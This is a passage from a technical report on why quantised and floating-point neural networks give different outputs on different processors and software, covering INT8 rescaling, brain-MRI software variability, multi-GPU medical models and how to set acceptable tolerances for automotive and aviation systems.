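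The sum in step 3 is exact as long as it fits in 32 bits, which it always does for up to about 131,000 products. Some Intel and AMD processors can still give a wrong sum because they first add pairs of products in 16 bits and clip anything above 32,767. For example, 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 should be 36,900 but becomes 32,767, so the total depends on which products the software pairs. ONNX Runtime's *Quantize ONNX Models* warns of this for unsigned inputs with signed weights. ARM processors and x86 processors with Intel's newer VNNI instructions do not have this problem.

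Specifications leave some of these choices open. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, which covers the successor to TensorFlow Lite, allows for slight hardware deviations and offers no hard guarantees. TOSA, a specification of neural network operations, calls for integer operations that CPUs, GPUs and other hardware can implement bit-exactly. However, *Add support for EXT-DOUBLEROUND and EXT-INEXACTROUND* (Chong, 2025), a compiler change, lists three rounding modes for TOSA's rescaling step, so two platforms would also have to use the same mode to agree.

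### Evidence that rescaling causes the difference

In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen (2026) isolated the rescaling step by giving two INT8 kernels on the same GPU identical integers from 448 layers of two language models. With the models' own scales, the kernels' outputs matched completely in only 18 layers. About five output values in a million differed, each by one step of the 16-bit output format. When Chen set every scale to a power of two, which makes the multiplications exact, all 448 layers matched. The integer sums were the same in both tests, so the differences must have come from rescaling and rounding.

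These tiny differences still changed 4.7% of the smaller model's next-token choices (a token is a word or part of a word). Among the 10% of choices with the smallest decision margins, 34% changed. No choice with a margin above about 9 changed.

In a follow-up, *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, Chen (2026) deliberately added mistakes to the rescaling step, such as cutting off digits instead of rounding. Checks that allowed a difference of one step missed four of the five kinds of mistake. Each mistake moved a number by at most one step, and two correct kernels can differ by that much. Comparing kernels this way can therefore confirm that their differences are small, but not that both round correctly.

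### The same classifier on five processors

Shin's study covers seven types of hardware, including ARM and Intel processors, GPUs and two vendors' AI accelerators. For the main comparison, Shin used one ResNet-50 file that included its scales and counted how often two processors chose the same top class across 1,000 images.

| Processors compared | Integer kernel | Same answer at 32 bits | Same answer at INT8 |
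|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson CPU and Raspberry Pi 5 | Same | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| i.MX8M Nano and Raspberry Pi 5 | Different | 1,000 | 965 |
| i.MX8M Nano and Intel Core i9 | Different | 1,000 | 961 |
| Jetson GPU and Jetson CPU | Different | 1,000 | 961 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 and Intel Core i9 | Different | 1,000 | 958 |

The Jetson AGX Orin is an NVIDIA computer for robots and other embedded uses. Its CPU agreed with a Raspberry Pi on every image but disagreed with the Orin's GPU on 39. This disagreement was again hard to see from accuracy, which was 76.2% on the GPU and 75.0% on the CPU.

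Shin describes the 32-bit results as bit-identical, but the comparison covered only the top class. The class scores may well have differed in their last digits.

The processors also ran different versions of ONNX Runtime, but this cannot explain the Intel result if all the CPU tests used the same images. The Jetson CPU ran the same version as the Intel processor, 1.23.2, but gave the same answers as the Raspberry Pi, so it must also disagree with the Intel processor on 42 images. The i.MX8M Nano ran a much older version, 1.17.1, which could explain some or all of its disagreements. The perfect 32-bit agreement does not rule this out, because a 32-bit model does not use the INT8 rescaling code. Clipped 16-bit sums might have affected the Intel processor, which lacks VNNI, but they cannot explain the disagreements between the other processors.

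Shin tested only one unit of each type of hardware, and the agreement figures come from one classifier, ResNet-50. It chooses among 1,000 classes, some very similar, so it may have more near-ties than a detector that looks only for pedestrians, cars and bicycles. The study also did not compare the positions of detected objects. The rate of about 4% is a good reason to test a vehicle's own detector, but it does not predict the rate for that detector.

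INT8 made the classifier 2.1 times as fast on the Jetson CPU but 1.8 times slower on the Intel processor. A developer may therefore prefer to test the 32-bit model on an Intel workstation and use INT8 only in the car, which makes results from the two harder to compare.

### Why different ARM processors can agree exactly

*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* seems to contradict the i.MX8M Nano result. It reports bit-identical INT8 outputs from a small classifier on three types of ARM processor, including the types in the Nano and the Raspberry Pi 5. On the Pi 5, switching to another set of kernels changed the 32-bit outputs for all 1,000 images, though none of the labels, and left the INT8 outputs unchanged.

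The study then ran two larger classifiers under TensorFlow Lite on a Raspberry Pi 4 and a Pi 5. The two boards appear to have used different multiplication instructions, since INT8 made one classifier five times as fast on the Pi 5 but no faster on the Pi 4. For each classifier, the outputs still matched across the boards on all 500 images. On a sample of 50 images, every intermediate number the group could read also matched, including the 32-bit sums.

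Both boards ran the same library release, so they probably multiplied differently but rescaled the same way. Shin's Nano and Raspberry Pi 5 ran releases that were far apart and may have rescaled differently. If they did, both results are correct, and Shin's conclusion that two units agree on every input only if they run the same integer kernel is too strong. A shared kernel is enough, but different kernels can also agree if they compute exact sums and follow the same rescaling rule.

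Quantisation changed 8.0% of one TensorFlow Lite model's labels and 6.8% of the other's, but it changed the same labels on both boards.

### Power-of-two scales

If every scale is a power of two, rescaling only moves the binary point, which different kernels should be able to do identically. Chen tested this on language models of three sizes. With power-of-two scales, the two GPU kernels produced identical text for all eight prompts at each size, whereas with ordinary scales they had not matched on any. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, changed little, by between −0.28% and +0.48%. An earlier attempt had raised it by 157%, almost entirely because Chen had changed the scales without recalculating the integer weights to match.

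The remedy failed when Shin tried it on ResNet-50 with the Raspberry Pi 5 and the Intel processor. Agreement fell from 958 images to 919 when Shin rounded each scale to the nearest power of two, and to 869 when Shin rounded up, which can almost double the size of an integer step. The differences between the two processors' scores grew by a factor of 2.35 with rounding to the nearest power and 4.34 with rounding up. Shin also checked whether the new scales had created more exact halves for the processors to round differently, but the number of near-halves barely changed. Shin concludes that the coarser steps enlarged the existing differences.

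The results may conflict because the two setups converted values back to 8-bit integers differently. Chen's kernels produced 16-bit floating-point numbers, and both versions used the same code to convert them back to 8-bit integers. Each of Shin's processors used its own kernels for that conversion. Power-of-two scales also cannot repair a sum that a processor has already clipped. A team that wants to use them should therefore test them on the two processors it plans to use.

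### Chips that do their own quantisation

Some AI accelerators do not use the developer's scales. When Shin submitted an INT8 ResNet-50 for a Qualcomm chip, the model compiled and ran without an error, but the chip did not use the supplied scales and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. The same file scored 75.3% on an Intel or AMD processor, so the file was sound. Quantising the model with Qualcomm's own tool raised accuracy on the chip to 73.5%.

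The compiler for a DEEPX accelerator rejected the same kind of file with an error message. This is safer because it leaves no model that someone could ship by accident. When given the 32-bit model instead, the compiler chose its own scales, and the resulting model reached 76.6%. It agreed with a CPU on 939 of 1,000 images, but this figure reflects differences in both scales and kernels.

A vendor's choice of scales can matter far more than rounding. When Shin quantised the convolutional part of DETR, an object detector, with ONNX Runtime's tools, its detection score fell by 37%. DEEPX's compiler quantised slightly more of the same detector with no measurable loss. The difference probably arose because ONNX Runtime set each scale from the largest value recorded on the calibration images. If most values lie below 10 but one reaches 100, that one value makes every step ten times coarser. DEEPX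 used a running average, which reduces the effect of such outliers.

### Mistakes that produce believable numbers

Perfect agreement can mean that both tests ran on the same processor. Shin's software listed TensorRT as available, but a missing library made it run the model on the CPU instead. It gave no error, and the only clue was the time per image, 11.83 milliseconds instead of 0.41. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* reports a similar problem and discards the affected runs, which had compared a CPU kernel with itself. Logging the kernels each run actually used would expose this mistake.

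Shin found two other mistakes that can distort a comparison:

- **Testing on a small subset.** Accuracy on 1,000 images was 9.77 percentage points higher on average than on the full set of 50,000. The gap varied between models, from 8.41 to 10.39 points, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct it. In three cases, the subset even reversed whether quantisation appeared to help or hurt.
- **Changing the image preparation.** A different way of resizing and cropping lowered accuracy by 1.07 points, about nine times the 0.12 points lost to quantisation. A team that changes both at once could easily blame the integers.

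### When two computers check each other

The Jetson's GPU and CPU disagreed on 3.9% of images. If two such processors checked each other in a vehicle at 30 frames a second, and each camera frame were like an independent draw from those images, they would raise about 1.2 false alarms a second (0.039 × 30). Warnings that frequent would be of little use to a driver or a safety controller.

Consecutive video frames show almost the same scene, so disagreements occur in groups. The average is still 1.2 disagreeing frames a second, provided that the test images are representative of the road. If each group typically lasts 15 frames, the car would have one half-second episode about every 13 seconds instead of scattered single frames.

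The grouping of disagreeing frames matters when engineers try to filter out false alarms. Suppose the system raises an alarm only after three disagreeing frames in a row. If disagreements were independent from frame to frame, this would happen about once every ten minutes. If they came in episodes of around 15 frames, most episodes would still trigger the alarm. Engineers can measure the length of these episodes on the same video sequences that show how long a pedestrian goes undetected.

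Exact comparison also conflicts with using diverse hardware to protect against shared failures, because different processors often come with different kernels. Using 32-bit arithmetic on both would help, judging by Shin's 1,000 out of 1,000, but lose the speed and memory savings of INT8. Running the same library on two kinds of ARM processor might give exact agreement, but a bug in that library could then affect both computers.

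A more practical approach is to compare the computers' descriptions of the road rather than their raw outputs. If one places a pedestrian 20.3 metres ahead and the other 20.4 metres, a tolerance of 0.5 metres would treat them as agreeing. This does not help when the two scores fall on opposite sides of a 0.50 cut-off, because one computer then reports no pedestrian to compare. Each computer could also share its weaker candidates, such as everything scoring above 0.40, and the system could raise an alarm only if one computer reports a pedestrian and the other has no candidate nearby.

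Looser checks can hide real faults. A failing computer that lowers every score by 0.05 would still list the pedestrian as a candidate, at 0.453 instead of 0.503, and the comparison would pass. Waiting for several frames also takes time, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres in three frames.

A vehicle with room for three computers could combine both kinds of check. Two identical computers running the same software with deterministic kernels could compare their outputs exactly, which would reveal a random fault in either one. A third computer with a different processor and software could compare its object positions with theirs, within a tolerance, to catch larger design faults that the identical pair share. ISO 26262's analysis of hardware differences would still apply to the third computer, and the engineers would need to justify the tolerance separately.

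## What has been measured in medical imaging

Most measurements of platform effects in medical imaging come from brain MRI (magnetic resonance imaging). In the 2010s, researchers found that a new operating system alone could change the measured volume of a brain structure by several percent. The software of that time reached its results by repeated adjustment. Trained neural networks that do the same jobs are much less sensitive to rounding, but none of the main studies reports how often changing the platform alters a network's decision on ordinary scans.

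### Brain volumes that changed with the computer

FreeSurfer, a widely used free package, measures the volume of brain structures and the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Gronenschild, Habets and colleagues (2012), in *The Effects of FreeSurfer Version, Workstation Type, and Macintosh Operating System Version*, processed the same 30 scans under different conditions. Their average differences, ignoring direction, were:

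| What changed | Volume | Cortical thickness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a repeat run on the same workstation) | 0% | 0% |
| Macintosh operating system, 10.5 to 10.6 | 3.3–4.1% | 1.4–1.6% |
| Workstation, Macintosh to Hewlett-Packard | 3.4–4.3% | 1.5–1.6% |
| FreeSurfer version, 4.3.1 or 4.5.0 to 5.0.0 | 8.6–8.9% | 2.7–2.8% |

The last row reflects a change that FreeSurfer's developers made to the method itself, not numerical variation. The workstation row mixes two causes, since the Macintoshes ran a 32-bit build of FreeSurfer and the Hewlett-Packard machine a 64-bit one. The operating system row is the cleanest comparison. It also shows that deterministic processing did not prevent differences between operating systems, because every workstation repeated its own results exactly.

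Differences of this size can matter clinically. Gronenschild and colleagues cite earlier work in which Alzheimer's disease thinned parts of the cortex by 2.3% to 13.6%, so the smallest disease effects were close to the effect of a new operating system. However, a new workstation or operating system changed the volumes of nine deep brain structures by about 2%, less than the average change of 3.2% between two scans of the same person in another earlier study.

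The changes mostly had no consistent direction. Between the two types of workstation, the average signed difference in volume was at most 0.13%, and no structure showed a statistically significant shift. A researcher who compared only group averages would have concluded that the workstations agreed, even though individual patients' volumes differed by about 4%.

In *Reproducibility of neuroimaging analyses across operating systems* (2015), Glatard, Lewis and colleagues looked for the cause by running the same software on two Linux systems whose mathematical libraries dated from 2006 and 2013. For part of the study, they used FSL, another brain imaging package, on scans of 150 people. They compared the resulting outlines with the Dice score, which is twice the number of shared voxels (three-dimensional pixels) divided by the total number in both outlines. A score of 1 means the outlines are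 identical, and 0 means they don't overlap.

The two systems differed more as the task became more complex. Separating the brain from the rest of the head gave identical results on both. Sorting brain tissue into types gave slightly different results for every person, with an average Dice score of 0.9997. For 15 deep structures in each person, only 286 of 2,250 outlines (12.7%) were identical. Most Dice scores for these structures were near 0.99, but the lowest was 0.59, and agreement was worst for small structures such as the amygdala.

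Glatard and colleagues then logged the program's calls to the mathematical library while it outlined one person's deep structures. The logs from the two systems matched for about 43 million calls. Then a cosine of about 0.866 differed by one unit in its last binary place, roughly 0.00000006. Within another million calls, the two runs were calling different functions. A plausible explanation is that the program rounded some numbers to integers to decide how many times to repeat a step. If one system computes 2.9999999 and the other 3.0000001, rounding down gives 2 on the first and 3 on the second.

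### Estimating reliable digits with random rounding

Running software on dozens of computers is slow, and nobody can test on an operating system that doesn't exist yet. Monte Carlo arithmetic imitates such changes on one computer by adding a tiny random error to each calculation. If the exact result of an operation is x, the program replaces it with

x + 2^(e−t) ξ

and then rounds as usual. Here e is the exponent of x, t is the number of binary digits in the format (24 for 32-bit numbers) and ξ is a random number between −1/2 and 1/2. The added error is therefore at most half a unit in the last digit.

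On a machine that keeps three decimal digits, 1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088 always rounds to 5.61. If a random error of up to 0.005 in either direction is added before rounding, the machine returns 5.61 in 88% of runs and 5.60 in 12%. An engineer repeats the whole program, typically ten times or more, and checks which digits of the final result stay the same. If three runs give scores of 0.73412, 0.73418 and 0.73409, only the first three digits look reliable.

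*Accurate simulation of operating system updates in neuroimaging using Monte-Carlo arithmetic* (2021) applied the method to updates like those that Glatard and colleagues had studied. *The Impact of Hardware Variability on Applications Packaged with Docker and Guix* compared it directly with changes of processor, by running the same packaged version of an FSL program for aligning brain scans on nine processor models. Changing the processor, changing the software environment and adding random rounding errors all disturbed the results by similar amounts, but the disturbances were uncorrelated. Random rounding can therefore indicate how large a platform difference to expect, but probably not which patient's result will change.

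The method also covers only rounding, so a conversion fault or a different way of resizing images would not appear in the simulated spread, however many times the engineer repeated the run. The spread does give a baseline for differences caused by rounding alone. *A numerical variability approach to results stability tests* (2023) proposes using it to decide whether results are still acceptable after an update to brain imaging software.

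### Neural networks against the older brain software

*Numerical Uncertainty of Convolutional Neural Networks Inference for Structural Brain MRI Analysis* (Gonzalez Pepe, Sivakolunthu and colleagues, 2023) used random rounding to compare two trained networks with FreeSurfer on scans of 32 people. The networks are SynthMorph, which warps a scan to line up with a standard brain (registration), and FastSurfer, which labels each voxel with the structure it belongs to (segmentation).

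| Task | Measure | Network | FreeSurfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration, aligned image | Reliable binary digits, out of 24 | 19.56 | 13.43 |
| Registration, warp applied to the scan | Reliable binary digits, out of 24 | 18.55 | 14.12 |
| Segmentation | Average Dice score between repeated runs | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The aligned image had almost six reliable decimal digits with SynthMorph and about four with FreeSurfer. FastSurfer varied significantly less than FreeSurfer in 31 of 35 brain regions. These Dice scores compare each program's noisy runs with one another, so they measure the consistency of the outlines, not their accuracy.

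SynthMorph's advantage in registration is probably larger than the table shows, because Gonzalez Pepe and colleagues disturbed every floating-point operation in SynthMorph but only the mathematical library's functions in FreeSurfer. They attribute the advantage to the fact that FreeSurfer repeatedly adjusts its answer to improve the fit, so a small error can lead the search to a different answer, while a trained network carries out a fixed series of simple operations.

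This is good evidence that 32-bit rounding rarely moves the outlines these networks draw by much. It is weaker evidence about products in hospitals, because the researchers simulated platform changes on CPUs instead of running the networks on different computers. They also had only five runs of FastSurfer per person, since each disturbed run took up to 17 days, and five runs could easily miss an uncommon change.

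The networks' stability also disappears when a developer retrains them. Gonzalez-Pepe, Sivakolunthu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain but Useful*, added random rounding while training FastSurfer and compared the resulting models' outlines. These varied more than FreeSurfer's in every region of the cortex. Among 33 deeper regions, they varied more in 12 and less in 3. Here the comparison probably puts FastSurfer at a disadvantage, because random errors were added to all of its operations but only to FreeSurfer's mathematical functions. Still, a developer who retrains a network on a new server, even with the same data, has produced a new model and needs to test it as one.

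Variation as large as FreeSurfer's can affect research conclusions. In *The practical impact of numerical variability on structural MRI measures*, Chatelain, Sokolowski and colleagues (2026) simulated different computing environments for FreeSurfer measurements in Parkinson's disease. Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues report that this study showed rounding noise could turn a positive clinical finding negative, or the reverse. Chatelain and colleagues also introduced a ratio of numerical variation to variation between people. If rounding typically moved a volume by 1% and people typically differed by 10%, the ratio would be 0.1. When the ratio is low, rounding is less likely to affect a study of group differences, but it could still move an individual patient's measurement across a nearby threshold.

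### Faster measurements with Fuzzy PyTorch

The 17-day runs made random rounding impractical for most product teams. In May 2026, *Fuzzy PyTorch* (Gonzalez-Pepe, Akhaddar and colleagues, 2026) presented a version of PyTorch with random rounding built in. This version runs 5 to 60 times as fast as Verrou, the tool behind the 17-day runs, and the group used it on models with up to 341 million parameters. For FastSurfer, it was 49 or 60 times as fast, depending on the type of random rounding. At those speeds, a 17-day run would take seven or eight hours, so a team could complete ten runs of one scan in about three days on a single machine.

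The new measurements support the earlier result for FastSurfer. Even the lowest Dice score between repeated runs was about 0.9985, so the outlines were stable. Some of the network's internal values, however, varied considerably in the background around the head, where one operation selected different positions from run to run. This variation did not affect the outlines because FastSurfer later discards the background. It could affect the results if a developer reused those internal values for another purpose, such as predicting a patient's age.

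A model that detects Parkinson's disease from speech showed a similar pattern. Its accuracy and other summary measures were as stable with random rounding as without it, because choosing the class with the highest probability hides small changes. The probabilities themselves had only about four reliable digits. This may be harmless in a product that reports only the class. If the product shows doctors the probability or compares it with a cut-off, the developer should measure the stability of the probability itself.

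Fuzzy PyTorch has two limitations for comparing platforms. It runs only on CPUs, so it cannot reproduce a GPU's choice of convolution algorithm. It also adds no random errors inside PyTorch's exponential and logarithm functions, because doing so produced badly wrong outputs. Glatard and colleagues traced some differences in results between operating systems to the exponential function, so Fuzzy PyTorch may underestimate the variation between platforms for a network that uses this function heavily.

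### Medical models on several GPUs

The September 2026 study by Wang and colleagues used real platform changes instead of simulated ones. They first ran each model on a single GPU with software from Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. They then ran the same weights on two or four GPUs with up to four serving frameworks, programs that run large models efficiently. Two models were classed as image-only, and three multimodal models answered questions about radiology images.

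To find images that only the multi-GPU model misread, their search program could change each pixel by up to 0.03, or about 8 of 255 brightness levels if pixels run from 0 to 1. At every step, it adjusted the image to make the single-GPU model more confident of the right answer and the multi-GPU model less confident. Wang and colleagues then repeated the two-GPU tests with higher precision in a few critical layers. The table gives the success rates before and after that change:

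| Model | DeepSpeed | FSDP | vLLM | TensorRT-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 27% → 0% | 22% → 0% | Not supported | Not supported |
| RCLIP | 41% → 1% | 38% → 0% | Not supported | Not supported |
| BLIP2 | 51% → 19% | 47% → 30% | 98% → 45% | 96% → 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33% → 13% | 42% → 4% | 93% → 86% | 47% → 46% |
| Qwen3-VL | 33% → 24% | 65% → 38% | 81% → 17% | 81% → 1% |

Including the four-GPU tests, the original rates ranged from 21% to 43% for the first two models and from 32% to 98% for the multimodal ones. **These are not failure rates for ordinary scans**, most of which may have much larger decision margins than the altered images. Wang and colleagues report no disagreement rate for unaltered images, and one can't be calculated from their search rates.

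The rates also depend on how long the search runs. A successful search took 17 steps on average for BLIP2 on two GPUs with vLLM, but 156 for Qwen2.5-VL with TensorRT-LLM. A shorter limit would probably have lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-VL much more than the rate for BLIP2.

Wang and colleagues looked for layers where the difference between platforms rose sharply above its level in all earlier layers. Using higher precision in those layers cut the average success rate from 56% to 21%, which suggests that rounding in a few layers caused much of the disagreement. The remedy barely helped Qwen2.5-VL with vLLM or TensorRT-LLM, so a team would have to test it on its own combination of model and software before relying on it.

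The tests changed the framework along with the number of GPUs, and the frameworks may also have used different precision, so splitting a model across GPUs was not necessarily the main cause. Going from two GPUs to four changed the success rate by no more than 9 percentage points, while changing the framework could double it. A hospital that moves to a new serving framework should therefore repeat its comparison even if it keeps the same number of GPUs.

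### Differences in text answers

Wang and colleagues did measure disagreement on unaltered inputs for one model, HuatuoGPT2-7B, which answers medical questions in text. They compared its ordinary configuration with DeepSpeed on two GPUs:

| Questions | Answers that differed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| US medical questions | 3,571 of 14,369 | 24.85% |
| Chinese medical questions | 8,838 of 34,253 | 25.80% |
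| Online health questions | 7,517 of 16,407 | 45.82% |

The study does not state what counted as a different answer. A rate of 25% would be alarming if the study compared the options chosen in a multiple-choice test. If it counted any change in wording, many of the differences could be harmless, such as "take it with meals" instead of "take it with food".

Comparing exact wording could produce rates like these even if individual words rarely differed between platforms. A language model generates one token at a time, and each token affects the ones after it. If each token had a 0.3% chance of changing, a 100-token answer would differ 26% of the time (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰) and a 200-token answer 45% of the time. These inputs are invented, so the calculation does not show that this happened, but it does show why answer length and the method of comparison matter.

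Wang and colleagues also do not report a control in which the model ran twice on the same platform. If the software chose words partly at random, or if its arithmetic varied between runs, some answers would have differed without any change of platform. A same-platform rate of differing answers near zero would make the platform a much more convincing explanation, though subtracting that rate from the reported one would not isolate the platform's effect exactly. The reported rates are also for text from one model, so they are weak evidence about image classifiers.

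### A lesion near a referral threshold

Imagine that a hospital refers patients to a specialist when software measures a lesion at 500 mm³ or more, roughly the volume of a ball 10 mm across. Each voxel is 1 mm³. On the reference platform, a network marks 503 voxels as lesion, so the hospital refers the patient. On the target platform, it marks 497 of those same voxels, so the hospital does not. The Dice score between the two outlines is

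2 × 497 / (503 + 497) = 0.994.

That is higher than FastSurfer's average of 0.99 in the 2023 study, yet the patient's care has changed. The Dice score measures overlap and does not depend on where the threshold lies.

A Dice score limits how far two volumes can differ. The shared part cannot be larger than the smaller outline, so for a score D, the smaller volume must be at least D / (2 − D) times the larger. At a score of 0.99, the smaller volume can be up to 2.0% below the larger, and at 0.92, up to 14.8%. Actual differences are usually smaller because the outline gains voxels in some places and loses them in others. When Gronenschild and colleagues changed the workstation or operating system, average Dice scores were 0.91 to 0.93 and average volume differences were only 3% to 4%.

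Small lesions need particular care. If the whole outline moves inward by 0.1 mm, a spherical lesion 10 mm across loses about 6% of its volume, compared with 1.5% for one 40 mm across. An average over many structures can hide a large error in a small one. If 34 brain regions agree perfectly and one small region has a Dice score of 0.65, the average score over all 35 is still 0.99.

A low Dice score can also exaggerate the effect on a decision. Two outlines of 520 voxels each that share only 416 have a Dice score of 0.80, but both lead to referral. The same disagreement could be serious if a surgeon used the outline to guide a biopsy, because the lesion's location would then matter as well as its size. The developer therefore needs to compare the result clinicians act on, which here is the referral.

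A second scan on the same machine could also change the decision for many patients this close to the threshold. But repeat scans tend to vary in both directions, whereas a new platform might make every lesion look slightly larger.

A consistent shift is especially misleading when doctors track growth. Suppose a hospital refers patients whose lesions have grown by at least 20%. A lesion that measures 500 mm³ at the first scan and 595 mm³ at the second has grown 19%, so the hospital does not refer the patient. If the hospital replaces its workstation between the scans and the new one measures everything 1% larger, the second volume becomes 601 mm³ and the apparent growth is 20.2%. Processing both scans on the new workstation gives 505 and 601 mm³, and the growth is 19% again. Gronenschild and colleagues recommend this kind of reprocessing for long-running studies, and the hospital only needs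 to have kept the original scan.

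## Setting how much difference is acceptable

Before comparing two platforms, a developer has to decide what counts as agreement. It could mean that the outputs are bit-exact, stay within a numerical tolerance, lead to the same decisions or give the same performance on a test set. Two platforms may agree by one of these criteria and disagree by another. EASA asks aviation applicants for a tolerance but lets them choose its size. In September 2025, Valot and colleagues published a way to calculate the tolerance from how far a model's accuracy exceeds what is needed.

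### What each criterion proves

| Criterion | What a pass proves | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-exact outputs | The reference platform's results hold on the target for every tested input | Control over the order and rounding of every operation, often with slower kernels | Mistakes that both platforms share |
| Numerical tolerance | No tested output moved by more than the stated amount | A justification for that amount | A small change that crosses a cut-off |
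| Equal decisions | Users would have seen the same decision for every tested input | A test set with enough inputs near the cut-offs | Changes in displayed scores, and near-ties outside the test set |
| Equal performance | Average quality on the test set held up | True answers for every input | Changed decisions that cancel out |

Of these criteria, equal performance gives an individual patient or pedestrian the least protection. MLCommons' *MLPerf Automotive Benchmarks*, a set of speed tests for vehicle computers, applies it by requiring one object detector to keep 99.9% of its reference accuracy of 0.7179, so its accuracy may fall to about 0.7172. Such a rule stops a manufacturer from sacrificing much accuracy for speed, but it does not limit how much the result for any single image can change. The pedestrian detector that found 9,900 people on a workstation and 9,895 in the car would pass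 a 99.9% rule for detections, even though one pedestrian's score fell from 0.91 to 0.12.

A tolerance can be absolute, such as 0.001, or relative, such as 0.1% of the result. It can also be set as a number of steps between neighbouring floating-point numbers. *DirectML Operator Tolerance Conformance*, a presentation about Microsoft's machine learning library for Windows, warns that no single form suits every operation. For example, the logarithm of a number very close to 1 is almost zero, so a harmless absolute error can be a very large relative error. An absolute tolerance is usually the most practical for a product's final scores, because cut-offs and decision margins are absolute too.

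Hardware specifications are a poor source for the acceptable difference. The TOSA specification from ML Platform has separate compliance rules for integer and floating-point operations. In May 2025, Arm added a warning that the precision requirements may change as more implementations are tested. Arm recorded that it made another change because some implementations could not meet the error bound for the sine function. Limits set this way describe what existing chips can achieve, which may be tighter or looser than a medical or driving decision requires.

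### Four levels of description

Valot and colleagues compare two versions of a network. The trained model is the network as it runs in the training framework, which they have already checked against the true answers. The implemented model is the version on the target, including the hardware, software and settings. They say the implemented model preserves the trained model's semantics if it follows the written model description and still meets every performance limit that the trained model met on the test data, even if its outputs differ.

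How far they change depends partly on how much the description fixes. The paper defines four levels, illustrated here with a sum of two products:

| Level | What the description fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematics, on ideal real numbers | y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b |
| SL1 | The number format and what happens when a result is out of range | Every value is a 32-bit floating-point number, and an overflow gives infinity |
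| SL2 | The order of all elementary operations and the approximations for functions such as exponentials | Add the two products first, then add b |
| SL3 | How the hardware carries out and rounds each operation | Multiply and add in separate instructions, and round to the nearest number |

Each level includes everything in the levels above it in the table. Two models that match at SL3 give bit-exact outputs. The compiler matters at SL3 because some processors keep extra digits while a number is in a register, their fastest storage, and round it when the program moves it to memory. A compiler that runs out of registers has to move numbers to memory, which can change the result.

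Matching at a higher level takes more work, but it leaves a smaller difference between platforms, so the trained model can meet the performance limit with a narrower margin.

Some disagreements start at SL0, where a tolerance is the wrong remedy. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) gives the example of max pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each window. When the windows don't fit the image, Keras can pad it on the right and bottom only, while PyTorch's setting pads opposite sides equally, so the windows cover different pixels. Because the two frameworks are then computing different functions, the developer has to add an explicit padding step to the description.

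### Turning spare accuracy into a tolerance

The calculation starts with an error limit that the trained model meets with some margin. For test sample i, let dᵢ be the trained model's error, and let eᵢ be the implemented model's output minus the trained model's. The implemented model's error is then dᵢ + eᵢ. The tolerance T is the largest magnitude allowed for any eᵢ.

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction. Since |dᵢ + eᵢ| cannot exceed |dᵢ| + |eᵢ|,

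MAE (implemented) ≤ MAE (trained) + T.

In the paper's main example, a model estimates a helicopter's weight. The model's mean absolute error (MAE) is 0.053 and the limit on MAE is 0.07, so its outputs may change by up to 0.07 − 0.053 = 0.017. These figures are consistent with weights rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If that range represented 4,000 kg, the tolerance would be 68 kg.

Bias is the average error with its direction included, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. In the worst case, the implementation moves every output by T in the direction of the existing bias:

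|bias (implemented)| ≤ |bias (trained)| + T.

The trained model's bias is −0.017 and the limit is 0.03 in either direction, which leaves a tolerance of 0.013. The paper lists 0.012, presumably because it used unrounded figures. Its formula for this case mistakenly subtracts the model's largest error, 0.55, which would make the tolerance negative.

The team repeats this for eight metrics and applies the smallest tolerance. That comes from R², the share of the variation in true weights that the model explains. R² falls as the average squared error rises, and

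(dᵢ + eᵢ)² = dᵢ² + 2dᵢeᵢ + eᵢ².

The last term is at most T². For the middle term, the paper uses 2T times the bias, which gives a tolerance of 0.008, but the middle term can be larger than that. Suppose two estimates are wrong by +0.05 and −0.05, so the bias is zero, and the implementation pushes each 0.01 further from the truth. The average squared error rises from 0.0025 to 0.0036, an increase of 0.0011, while the paper's formula allows for only 0.0001.

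The middle term is at most 2T times the MAE, where T is the tolerance and the MAE is 0.053. The trained model's R² is 0.841 and must not fall below 0.83. Given the variance implied by the paper's other figures, the average squared error can therefore rise by about 0.00035. Solving T² + 2T × 0.053 = 0.00035 gives a tolerance of about 0.003.

### Results for the weight estimator

The network takes 20 flight measurements at each of 16 points in time. The team trained it in Keras with 32-bit numbers (FP32) and tested it on 4,288 samples. To test it on embedded hardware, they generated C code and ran it on an NXP T1042 processor. They tried the other number formats in a modified ONNX Runtime on an Intel server.

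| Number format | Where it ran | Largest difference from the trained model | Paper's tolerance, 0.008 | Safe bound, about 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | T1042 | 0.0000007 | Pass | Pass |
| INT16 | Server | 0.0004 | Pass | Pass |
| INT14 | Server | 0.002 | Pass | Pass |
| FP16 | Server | 0.003 | Pass | Too close to call |
| BF16 | Server | 0.02 | Fail | Fail |
| INT12 | Server | 0.02 | Fail | Fail |
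| INT10 | Server | 0.03 | Fail | Fail |

BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 has 8 significant binary digits compared with FP16's 11, which explains its larger error. The FP32 result is convincing under either formula because the difference is thousands of times smaller than the tolerance. For FP16, both the difference and the safe bound are rounded to one digit, so the published figures are not precise enough to determine whether the difference is acceptable. The team could determine this for the test set by calculating R² from the FP16 outputs.

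A model that fails in this table may still be accurate enough. A model within the tolerance is guaranteed to meet the limits, but one that exceeds it may also meet them if its changes happen to be harmless. The server results also reflect the number format more than the platform, because only the FP32 version ran on the embedded processor.

The paper's second model, which estimates loads on a helicopter, is weaker evidence because its rounded differences conflict with its pass/fail results. Two formats with a listed difference of 0.01 are marked as failing a tolerance of 0.015, which they should pass.

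### Classes and boxes

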